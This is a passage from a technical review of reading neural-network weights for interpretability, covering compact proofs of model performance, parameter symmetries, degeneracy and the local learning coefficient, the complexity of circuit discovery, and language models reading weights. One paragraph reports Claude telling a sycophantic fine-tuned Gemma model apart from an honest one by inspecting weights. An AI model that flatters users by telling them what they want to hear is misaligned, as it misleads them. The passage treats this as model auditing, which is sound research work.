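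Claude wrote networks for control tasks and games without feedback on how well they worked. On four of five tasks, they beat networks trained for 100,000 steps. Claude also wrote a Go network with 1.48 million weights, which won 85% to 94% of its games against each of three trained opponents, though Kundu notes that these were much weaker than the opponents in the original study. According to Kundu, every network that Claude wrote without feedback for the control tasks and games implements a controller already known from textbooks. Claude was therefore translating known algorithms into weights, much as Tracr does. The results show that those algorithms are enough for the tasks, but a trained network could have learned a different one.

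The repairs illustrate this gap more directly. Both studies tried to improve the maths score of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced the repetition to one direction that two MLP layers write into the stream. Removing that direction raised the score on a standard set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Claude rescaled the final normalization layer, which makes the model's choice of words more random, and adjusted the logits of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning, without changing the internal layers. The score rose from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, depending on how often Claude could run the model on practice problems. Because both edits worked, neither success is enough to establish where the repetition came from.

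Claude had mixed success at reading weights. Kundu gave it the middle layers of three small language models, without their embeddings, and let it do calculations on the weights but not run the models. In all 15 runs, the heads Claude named included the model's main induction head, which Claude found by computing QK and OV products. When asked what language each model had been trained on, Claude answered "English" all 15 times, though one model had learned Python and another romanized Japanese.

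In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) found a similar pattern with image classifiers. In a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, Claude noticed that the output weights separate four classes (the vehicles) from the other six (the animals). Ahmed then renumbered the outputs. Claude still found the group of four at its new position but named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, so it called the airplane output "bird". Even with the weights scrambled, its best guess for the dataset was CIFAR-10. Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, but the renumbering test is a good way to distinguish between what a reader gets from the weights and what it already knows about popular datasets.

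### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A rebuilt network can be right about the task and wrong about the trained network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore prove things about the trained network itself. The method needs a *verifier*, a program that takes the trained weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$ and returns a number $V(\theta, E)$. The researchers have to show that

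$$V(\theta, E) \le \text{accuracy}(\theta)$$

for every explanation, including wrong ones. A bad explanation can then make the guarantee useless, but it can't make it false.

A verifier could ignore the explanation and run the network on every input. This would give the exact accuracy, but it would take far too long for any realistic network. A verifier could also return zero every time, which is instant and correct as a lower bound but uninformative. An explanation helps if it produces a guarantee close to the true accuracy with much less computation than trying every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see this as a way to judge any causal explanation for both accuracy and simplicity, however researchers found it.

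Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to.

Both parts are visible in the weights. In the QK table, the score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the source number, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. A 51 therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a 50. In the OV table, every number above about 6 raises its own logit the most. The exceptions hardly matter, because all four numbers are below 7 in only about one input in 7,000.

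### From 16.8 million inputs to a few tables

The first big saving comes from the way attention adds up its sources. Fix the last number, the largest number and one wrong answer. The wrong answer's lead over the right one, multiplied by the softmax's denominator, is a sum of one term per position. If we ignore the small effect of position, it has the form $F + g(x) + g(y)$, where $F$ comes from the two fixed numbers and $x$ and $y$ are the other two. This can be rewritten as

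$$F + g(x) + g(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F + 2g(x)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F + 2g(y)\big]$$

The first bracket is the wrong answer's lead when both of the other numbers are $x$, and the second is its lead when both are $y$. If the model gets those two inputs right, both brackets are negative, so it gets the mixed input right too. The verifier therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

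To go further, the verifier has to use the explanation. Since much smaller numbers get little attention, it can treat any of them as the most harmful one. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*, because it gives the unexplained part of a network the worst possible value instead of zero or an average. A proof has to cover the worst case, which the opponent in VPD may miss.

The table gives averages over the 151 models. The last column counts the values that someone who accepts the proof's assumptions would still have to look up to describe the model completely.

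| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| At most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also group the small numbers | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Also treat the QK table as one pattern | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |

Proofs that take less computation generally give weaker guarantees. The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But it barely uses the explanation. It relies on the design of the transformer and on the order of the numbers not mattering much, and doesn't need the fact that the head gives more weight to large numbers. The proofs that do use this fact guarantee only about 70% accuracy.

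Gross and colleagues did find a link between the guarantee and how well the explanation fits. Some of their proofs assume that the QK table is a single pattern. With these proofs, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose tables were closer to a single pattern, even when the proofs were equally long.

The guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Suppose a verifier must find the lowest value of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$, but trying every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$ would take too much computation. It can minimize each part separately, but the two minima may use different values of $y$. If $f = -10$ and $g = 10$ when $y = 1$, and both are 0 when $y = 0$, the sum is always 0, but the separate minima add up to −10. Moving the average of $g$ over $z$ into $f$ before minimizing fixes this. Without this step, the 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%, even with the same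 explanation and models.

### Why small errors ruin a proof

No trained network matches its explanation exactly, so a proof has to allow for the differences. The QK table in these models comes from multiplying the embedding, query and key matrices, each of which also has one main pattern plus small deviations. Gross and colleagues tried to save time by bounding the deviations in each matrix separately. The resulting bound on the table's error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

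A rough calculation shows how this happens. The models' vectors have 32 entries, so each entry of a matrix product is a sum of 32 terms. If the errors in those terms are equal in size and random in sign, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times a single error. In the worst case they all have the same sign, and the total is 32 times a single error, or about 5.7 times the typical total. The QK table takes three such multiplications, so its worst-case error is about $5.7^3 \approx 180$ times the typical one. The gap would keep growing with more layers.

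The researchers could rule out the worst case by multiplying the matrices in full, but they wanted to avoid that computation. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up, and suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates could probably be made for larger networks, but they would not be guarantees.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

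The max-of-four models have no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the MLP in transformers that add modulo 59 with constant attention, the kind that use the Pizza algorithm. Yip and colleagues point out that earlier work had confirmed the algorithm's angle-doubling step in these transformers by running the MLP on every input, but had not explained how the neurons perform it.

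They found that nearly every neuron has one main frequency, and that its outgoing phase is almost exactly twice its incoming phase $\phi$. This is the relation in Wang and colleagues' construction when the two incoming phases are equal. If the phases are spread evenly round the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi)\big]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

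Here $k$ is the frequency times $2\pi/59$. Each neuron acts as one rectangle in the usual approximation of the area under a curve. Its phase determines the rectangle's height, and the size of its weights determines the width.

This gives a quick way to bound the error. A ReLU is half its input plus half the input's absolute value. The linear part is easy to handle separately. For the absolute-value part, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so at any point the curve and the rectangle differ by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Summing these bounds over the neurons and adding a term for phases that aren't exactly doubled takes one pass through the weights, and the result holds for every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

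For the main network's four frequencies, the proven limit on the error was 48% to 70% of the average size of the integral. The actual error, which Yip and colleagues found by trying every input, was only 3% to 5%. The proof therefore supports their account only loosely. It also limits only the error in this part of the MLP's output, so it doesn't guarantee right answers. They then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, the incoming and outgoing frequencies matched for every neuron, so the account describes many of these networks well, but not all.

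The integral also leaves out something that the network does. The Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the main network's logits, but the Clock formula explained 98%, even though constant attention can't multiply. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. Up to a constant factor, it adds

$$-\cos(k(a-b))\,\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

to the logits. When $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on the circle, the Pizza's own signal almost vanishes. But $\cos(k(a-b))$ is then close to −1, so the second wave raises the right answer. Anyone who had fitted the two formulas to the outputs alone would have concluded that this network runs the Clock.

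### Choosing between published explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare explanations that other researchers had published. Their main networks take two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and have to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the two applied in succession. One team had claimed that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Another had argued that they use a different algorithm, based on certain subsets of the rearrangements.

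Wu and colleagues found a pattern in the weights that both teams had missed. In the simplest case, it amounts to giving each object $i$ a height $a_i$. To score a candidate answer, undo the two input rearrangements and call what is left $\sigma$. If the answer is right, $\sigma$ leaves every object where it is. Their formula for the circuit then simplifies to

$$\text{score} = \text{constant} - \sum_i \text{ReLU}\big(a_{\sigma(i)} - a_i\big)$$

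so a candidate loses points whenever $\sigma$ moves an object to the place of a higher one. With heights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, an answer that wrongly swaps the first two objects loses 1 point, while the right answer loses nothing. The circuit needs neurons for all 25 ordered pairs of objects, and the explanation gives a formula for each neuron's weights.

Their verifier uses these formulas to build an idealized network, much as in a rebuild, and compares it with the trained one. In the idealized network, the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong answer's logit by the same amount for all 14,400 input pairs. The verifier then calculates an upper bound on how far the trained network's logits can be from the idealized ones. Wherever this bound is too small for a wrong answer to overtake the right one, the trained network must be right.

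The verifier ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. A high guarantee is strong evidence that the explanation captures most of what matters in a network's weights. When the guarantee is lower, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof technique is too crude.

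The failure of the earlier explanations is weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues wrote the verifiers for those explanations as well as for their own, and in the max-of-four models a single algebraic trick can double a guarantee, so someone else might find a better proof from the earlier explanations. Wu and colleagues also treat them as incomplete descriptions that their own explanation brings closer together. The proofs therefore favour the more detailed explanation but don't show that the others are false.

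## What follows from the fact that different weights can compute the same function?

In Wang and colleagues' formula for a modular-addition network, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights follow waves of the same height. We could double all the incoming weights and halve all the outgoing ones without changing the network's score for any answer. Trained networks' weights can also be changed without affecting the output, and transformers allow many more such changes. So a claim about weights may describe how a network works, or only which of many equivalent sets of weights training happened to produce.

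### Changing the weights but not the function

A *parameter symmetry* is a change of the weights that leaves the network's output the same on every input. The simplest one reorders the hidden neurons of an MLP layer $y = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b)$. For any permutation matrix $P$:

$$W_{\text{in}} \to P W_{\text{in}}, \qquad b \to P b, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to W_{\text{out}} P^\top$$

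ReLU layers also allow rescaling, because $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. One can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and offset by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. In the XOR network $y = h_1 - 2h_2$, taking $c = 2$ for the second neuron gives

$$h_2' = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2'$$

On (1, 1), the original computes 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 and the new version computes 2 − 2 = 0. On (0.75, 0.75), the original computes 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the new version computes 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

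GELU layers don't allow this, since doubling a neuron's input doesn't exactly double its output. Attention allows much more, because, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out, it applies no nonlinear function to each entry separately. For any invertible matrices $A$ and $B$, one can make these replacements in a head:

$$W_Q \to A W_Q, \quad W_K \to (A^{-1})^\top W_K, \qquad W_V \to B W_V, \quad W_O \to W_O B^{-1}$$

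$A$ and $B$ cancel in the QK and OV products. If the head's queries have 64 entries, $A$ contains 4,096 numbers that anyone can choose almost freely.

Rotary position encoding restricts $A$, which must commute with the rotation between queries and keys at every distance. *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains that this leaves one angle for each pair of entries. Each pair also has a scaling factor, which brings the total to 64 numbers. $B$ stays unrestricted. Query heads that share a key head must also share $A$.

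One can even rotate the residual stream. For a rotation matrix $R$, every matrix that writes to the stream changes in one way and every matrix that reads from it in another:

$$W_{\text{write}} \to R\,W_{\text{write}}, \qquad W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}}\,R^\top$$

*ARO* (2026) shows that this works with RMSNorm, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. One first has to fold the layer's entry-by-entry scaling into the next matrix. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so $R$ must keep the direction in which all entries are equal. Without normalization, $R$ could be any invertible matrix, with $R^{-1}$ in place of $R^\top$.

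### Which claims survive

A claim about how the network computes its function should still be true after any of these changes. In the earlier notation, if $\Theta_E$ contains one set of weights, it should contain all the equivalent ones. Otherwise, whether an explanation passes could depend on which of the equivalent sets training happened to produce.

| Quantity | After a change inside a layer | After rotating the stream |
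|---|---|---|
| One entry of $W_K$ | Different | Different |
| One entry of $W_{QK}$ | Same | Different |
| Eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ or $W_{OV}$ | Same | Same |
| One entry of the token table $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ | Same | Same |
| Length of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights | Different | Same |

The token tables are the safest, since their rows and columns both correspond to tokens, which have fixed meanings. Eigenvalues depend on the normalization. In a model without normalization, one could double the residual stream and adjust the weights to keep the function the same, which would divide the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ by 4 but leave those of $W_{OV}$ unchanged.

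Two earlier statements about the XOR network need correcting. The first was that "$h_1$ counts the inputs that are on" permits only input weights of 1. Weights of 3 and 3 also count the inputs, in units of 3, so the explanation should permit any equal positive weights with a zero offset. The second was that the outgoing weight of −2 favours counting over logic gates, but rescaling turned that weight into −1. The argument still works if it is based on contributions (activation times outgoing weight) instead of the outgoing weight alone. In every rescaled version, $h_1$ contributes 1 when one input is on and 2 when both are, whereas an OR gate would contribute the same amount in both cases.

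Distance in parameter space isn't a reliable measure of fit either. The original XOR network is 2 units away from the nearest network that computes its output from the difference of its inputs. If we divide its incoming weights and offsets by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100, the distance falls to 0.02 without any change in the outputs.

Virtual weights between transcoder features have a similar problem. In the example where one feature's decoder vector and another's encoder vector gave a connection strength of 5, doubling the first feature's encoder and offset and halving its decoder cuts the strength to 2.5. The feature is now twice as active, so its contribution is the same. A list of virtual weights sorted by size therefore depends partly on how someone chose to scale the features. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that rescaling a head's query and key matrices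 also changes their gradients, in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size may change too. Multiplying each weight by its gradient cancels the scaling factors.

### When single weights do mean something

Some architectures give individual entries of an activation vector a meaning. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating an MLP's hidden layer would generally change the function. If a neuron detects curves, it therefore does so in every equivalent version of the network, though its index may differ. A zero weight from a pixel to a ReLU neuron also stays zero. Rotary encoding similarly gives meaning to pairs of query and key entries, because it rotates each pair at its own speed.

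Training can also favour a basis. Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, which pushes each ReLU neuron towards incoming and outgoing weight vectors of equal length. Rotating a head doesn't change that sum, so weight decay doesn't favour one rotated version over another. A penalty on nonzero weights can, because most rotations would make zero weights nonzero. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so it may also favour particular axes of the residual stream.

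Equivalent weights can behave differently if training continues. Suppose a neuron that is on has one incoming weight $w$ and one outgoing weight $u$, so that its output depends only on their product. A small step of gradient descent changes $uw$ by an amount proportional to $u^2 + w^2$. That sum is 2 if both weights are 1, but about 100 if they are 10 and 0.1, so the second version learns about 50 times faster at first. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), no standard optimizer treats all equivalent versions of a transformer alike. Predicting the effects of fine-tuning may therefore require facts about the weights that are irrelevant to what the network computes now.

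### Weights that are free only on the data

If we add a third neuron, $h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$, to the XOR network, it never turns on for binary inputs, because they add up to at most 2. Its outgoing weight $v$ can therefore take any value without changing the output on those inputs. Its incoming weights and offset can also change, as long as the neuron stays off. But on (2, 2) the output is $-2 + v$, so changing $v$ isn't a symmetry of the whole function. *Degeneracy* is the broader term for any freedom to change the weights without raising the loss, even if the changes alter the output on inputs outside the data.

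Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify three internal causes of it. A layer's activations may be linearly dependent on the data, which frees one weight into each neuron of the next layer. A neuron that is always off is the simplest case. The gradients passed back to a layer may be linearly dependent too, which means that small changes to some combinations of its inputs have no effect on the output. The remaining cause is that two ReLU neurons may be on for exactly the same inputs. For binary inputs,

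$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) = \text{ReLU}(3x_1 + 2x_2)$$

so it makes no difference on this data whether two neurons share the work or one does it all. Attention heads can be interchangeable in the same way. If two heads in a layer always attend to the same places, only the sum of their OV products matters, and asking which of them does the copying has no answer on that data.

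Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such weights hide the structure researchers are looking for. They acknowledge that a weight that is free on the training data may affect the output on other inputs, but weight decay tends to push it towards zero. In the XOR example, $v$ would shrink and the output on (2, 2) would approach −2.

### Measuring how much freedom there is

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a way to measure this freedom. Take the trained weights $\theta^*$ and consider all nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of theirs. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of that region, and for small $\epsilon$

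$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\epsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*, or LLC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* as a measure of a network's complexity. The constant $c$ and the whole number $m$ matter less. A parameter with an ordinary quadratic effect on the loss adds ½ to $\lambda$ and one with no effect adds nothing, so $2\lambda$ works as an effective number of parameters.

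| Loss near the minimum | Shape of the low-loss region | $\lambda$ | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | Disc | 1 | 2 |
| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ free | Strip | ½ | 1 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^4$ | Flattened oval | ¾ | 1½ |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | Cross | ½ | 1 |

In the last row, either weight can change while the other is zero, but they can't both change. The LLC correctly gives one effective parameter, whereas counting free directions one at a time would give none. Adding the idle neuron to the XOR network adds four parameters without changing $\lambda$. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) gives the effective number of parameters in a product of two matrices, such as $W_O W_V$, as $r(2d - r)$, where $r$ is the inner dimension and $d$ the outer one. For a head with $r = 64$ and $d = 768$, this is 94,208, which is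 the 98,304 entries of the two matrices minus the 4,096 in $B$.

Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables, unlike the curvature of the loss, which changes when the weights are rescaled. The LLC also predicts which solutions an ideal Bayesian learner would favor. With $n$ training examples and equal losses, the probability the learner assigns to a solution is roughly proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the LLC. With a million examples, lowering $\lambda$ by 2 therefore makes a solution about $10^{12}$ times more likely. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, but Lau and colleagues found that training settings that gave a ResNet18 image classifier a lower LLC also gave it higher test accuracy.

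Two very different mechanisms can have the same LLC, so an LLC doesn't identify an algorithm. It is also hard to measure in large models. The usual estimator makes random changes to the weights near $\theta^*$ and averages the increase in loss. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, report that with standard settings in Pythia-1B, those changes were several times the size of the weights and altered the model's predictions. They used smaller changes and compared the loss geometry with a circuit for matching brackets, which they had found by intervening on the model. Between training checkpoints, changes in a component's average curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal effect, but much of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model.

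### From free directions to parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues adapted the local learning coefficient (LLC) for interpretability by replacing the training loss with a *behavioural loss*, the average squared difference from the original network's outputs, so that a different function with the same training loss wouldn't count as equivalent. They also kept the loss tolerance $\epsilon$ above zero, so that differences small enough to be noise don't affect the measure. For the loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$ with $c = 0.1$, the effective number of parameters is about one half at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and one at $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. They leave open how to choose $\epsilon$, but conjecture that a description without any arbitrary weights would need only the effective number of parameters.

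Their practical proposal was to rewrite each layer in new coordinates, dropping directions that never vary or never affect the output. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this against principal component analysis, a standard method that orders directions by how much the activations vary along them. In small image classifiers, the new coordinates needed fewer connections and put the difference between animals and vehicles in a single direction. In one classifier, setting the activation along that direction to its average for the correct group raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. Results on modular addition were mixed. In GPT-2 Small and a smaller language model, the connections were sparser in some layers, but the directions were no easier to interpret.

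They suspect that the method failed because it can't find more features than a layer has dimensions, so it can't handle superposition. Several of the same researchers then developed parameter decomposition, which doesn't have this limit. It still relies on degeneracy, but looks for it one input at a time. Braun and colleagues give the example of a model that stores the fact that the sky is blue along one direction in parameter space. Removing that direction should change nothing on inputs that don't involve this fact, even though it would change the model's output on inputs that do. By 2026, researchers had applied this approach to the 67-million-parameter language model described earlier.

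### Many weights or many explanations

Symmetry and degeneracy allow many sets of weights to compute the same function. Solving that problem wouldn't solve non-identifiability, where many explanations fit the same set of weights. For example, one could put every ReLU network into a standard form by scaling each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and listing the neurons in a fixed order. All reordered and rescaled versions of the XOR network would then have the same weights, but the explanations "count" and "OR" would both still fit them.

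It would also be a mistake to treat all weights that give the same outputs on the data as equivalent. The two XOR networks described earlier would then count as one, and a reader couldn't say whether a network uses the sum of its inputs or their difference. A reader should therefore ignore changes that only reorder, rescale or rotate the intermediate values, but keep differences in how the network computes the answer.

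## How large a network can be checked against its weights?

A reader can quickly check a specific claim against the weights, even in a large model. For example, to check whether an attention head copies, a reader can multiply out its OV table and inspect it. Showing that no other part of the network matters, or finding a mechanism when nobody has proposed one, takes far longer. Researchers then have to consider all the connections at once, and the number of connections grows faster than the network does.

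### Counting the connections

Suppose a researcher has trained a transcoder with $N$ features for each of a model's $L$ MLP layers. Every feature can affect every feature in every later layer. There are $L(L-1)/2$ pairs of layers, so the number of direct virtual weights is

$$N^2 \cdot \frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

A network with 20 layers and 100,000 features per layer has $10^{10}$ weights between features for each of the 190 pairs of layers, or 1.9 trillion in total. A person who looked at one weight per second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 264,000 years to get through them all.

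Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and about 2.6 billion parameters. With the same number of features per layer, it would have 3.25 trillion virtual weights, more than a thousand per parameter. The one-layer model that Turner and colleagues expanded had only about a hundred per parameter. The formula also leaves out attention. In a model with 20 layers and eight heads per layer, paths through one head would add another 106 trillion virtual weights.

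Most of these weights probably do very little and wouldn't need to be read, but skipping 99% of the 1.9 trillion would still leave 19 billion. Deleting 99% of the virtual weights in the one-layer model also badly hurt its performance. Ranking connections by weights adjusted for how often their two features are active together shortens the list, but *Circuit Insights* points out that these adjusted weights can differ a lot from the transcoder's own. *Matryoshka attribution* filtered out interference in a toy network with only 16,384 virtual weights.

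### Which questions about circuits are hard to answer?

Faster computers may not be enough to check large networks, because some questions about circuits are computationally hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the work needed to answer such questions grows with the size of an MLP. They call a circuit, meaning a set of neurons, *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are deleted.

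| Question | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most $u$ neurons? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can deleting at most $u$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is it harmless to delete any $k$ or fewer neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
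| Which sufficient circuit contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it? | Polynomial time | Open |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Computer scientists don't expect anyone to find a polynomial-time method that always works for problems in the table's other classes. One can at least check a proposed answer to an NP-complete question quickly, here by running the proposed circuit once. The $\Sigma_2^p$ version is presumably harder because even checking a proposed circuit requires ruling out failure on every possible input.

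The problem remains difficult even for shallow networks, and even when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size. The counting result also suggests that nobody will find a fast general way to extend Méloux and colleagues' count of perfect circuits to large MLPs.

The question about harmless deletions resembles parameter decomposition's requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination. Twenty components have about a million combinations, and a computer can try them all. In Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a 67-million-parameter model, nearly 9,800 subcomponents are supposedly unneeded at a typical position, and the number of combinations has more than 2,900 digits. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the question stays manageable for one input if the set of neurons is small, but their result doesn't help with nearly 9,800 subcomponents.

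These worst-case results show that no method can be fast on every MLP, assuming that standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP hold. The networks that training produces may be easier. Researchers can also translate the NP-complete questions into logic problems that have good solvers, or settle for a weaker result.

The last question in the table is an example of asking for less. If the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, then deleting neurons one by one in any fixed order must change the output from right to wrong at some step. The neuron deleted at that step is essential to the circuit that remained just before the deletion. A researcher can find such a step by repeatedly halving the range of steps, which takes about 20 runs for a million neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons it doesn't need.

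Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks have enough structure to make the harder questions easy, since existing search methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or inconsistent. That evidence is indirect, because results could also differ if a network has several sufficient circuits, even if each is easy to find.

It is still easy to check a particular weight or multiply two matrices. A proposed explanation can therefore be easy to compare with the weights, even if nobody could have found it by a general search. It is harder to check that the explanation is the smallest possible or that it holds for every input.

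### Handing the weights to a language model

A language model could do some of the reading, but pasting the weights into a prompt works only for tiny networks. Kundu needed about 35,800 tokens to give Claude Opus 5.5 a network with 13,586 weights, even in a compact format. At that rate, a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 70 billion tokens.

For bigger networks, Claude loaded the weights into a Python session and did calculations on them. One experiment used pairs of fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, each version with about 100 million trainable weights. One version in each pair was honest and the other was sycophantic, so it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Claude picked the sycophantic one in all six attempts, without running either model. GPT-6 Astra had failed all four attempts at a similar task in the original study. The chance of guessing all six correctly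 is 1 in 64, so Claude probably found something in the weights. However, choosing between two models requires much less than explaining how either works.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, has a language model describe one weight at a time. The method, from July 2026, sets a weight to zero and records where the network's predictions change. It shows Gemini 3 Flash the text around the most affected positions and asks for short Python functions that identify where the weight matters. To score a function $f$, it removes the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true:

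$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}$$

Here $\text{CE}_0$ is the original loss, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $\text{CE}_f$ is the loss with it restored only where $f$ is true. The *inverse* is the same calculation for positions where $f$ is false. A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and $f$ is true at no more than half of all positions. A function that is true at random on half the positions would get about 0.5 for both recovery and the inverse.

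One weight in a sparse model trained on Python code passes easily. The function for it checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight only where the token is one of these recovers 100% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovers none.

The researchers sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models and tested the best of 100 candidate functions for each. The strictest test requires the average score over ten new samples of text to be reliably high.

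| Model | Same text as the function was written from | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the share of interpretable weights as 12% to 31%, a range that doesn't match any of these columns. The strict figures of 9.6% and 15.0% are safer. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, which have the same architecture but differ in sparsity. On the strict test, the sparse one has about six times as large a share of interpretable weights as the other. Changing the language model that writes the functions can shift the percentages by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stays the same.

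These descriptions cover when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Most of the functions just look up a single token. Still, looking at individual weights can add detail that activations hide. One neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Its incoming weights show that punctuation and verbs such as "thought" and "believed" suppress it.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation if those that are exactly zero are included. That is true but a bit generous, because about 99% of the weights in the Python model are zero and most of the nonzero weights fail the test. The method would also be expensive to apply to a full list of virtual weights. At 100 language-model calls per weight and a hundredth of a cent per call, 1.9 trillion weights would cost $19 billion, before counting the cost of running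 the network to score each function.

### Splitting matrices more cheaply

Training a network with sparse weights from the start is expensive. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, cite an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an equally capable dense model. Their own method, published in August 2026, starts from an ordinary trained model and replaces a weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones:

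$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ reads from a few inputs, and the matching row of $B$ writes to a few outputs. The method fits the entries to match the outputs of the original matrix $W$ on a small amount of text. A second version uses no text and fits $AB$ to $W$ directly.

The method was tested on one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small, three Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-27B. For each task, one test kept the highest-ranked pieces, set the rest to their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. Another test removed the highest-ranked pieces instead. In GPT-2 Small, the method needed fewer connections than a transcoder or a modified form of VPD to reach the same scores on all four tasks, and it used less than 1% as much text. It had a similar advantage in Qwen3.5-27B.

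A *singular value decomposition*, or SVD, splits a matrix into rank-one pieces that add up to it exactly, but each piece usually connects to nearly every input and output. Circuits built from these pieces needed more connections than circuits built from the sparse factors $A$ and $B$, whose product only approximates the original matrix $W$. When $A$ and $B$ had a quarter as many nonzero entries as $W$, the difference between $AB$ and $W$ was 37% of the size of $W$ in the version fitted without text and 42% in the version fitted to outputs, although the version fitted to outputs predicted text better. An explanation can therefore describe $A$ and $B$ correctly but still be inaccurate about $W$.

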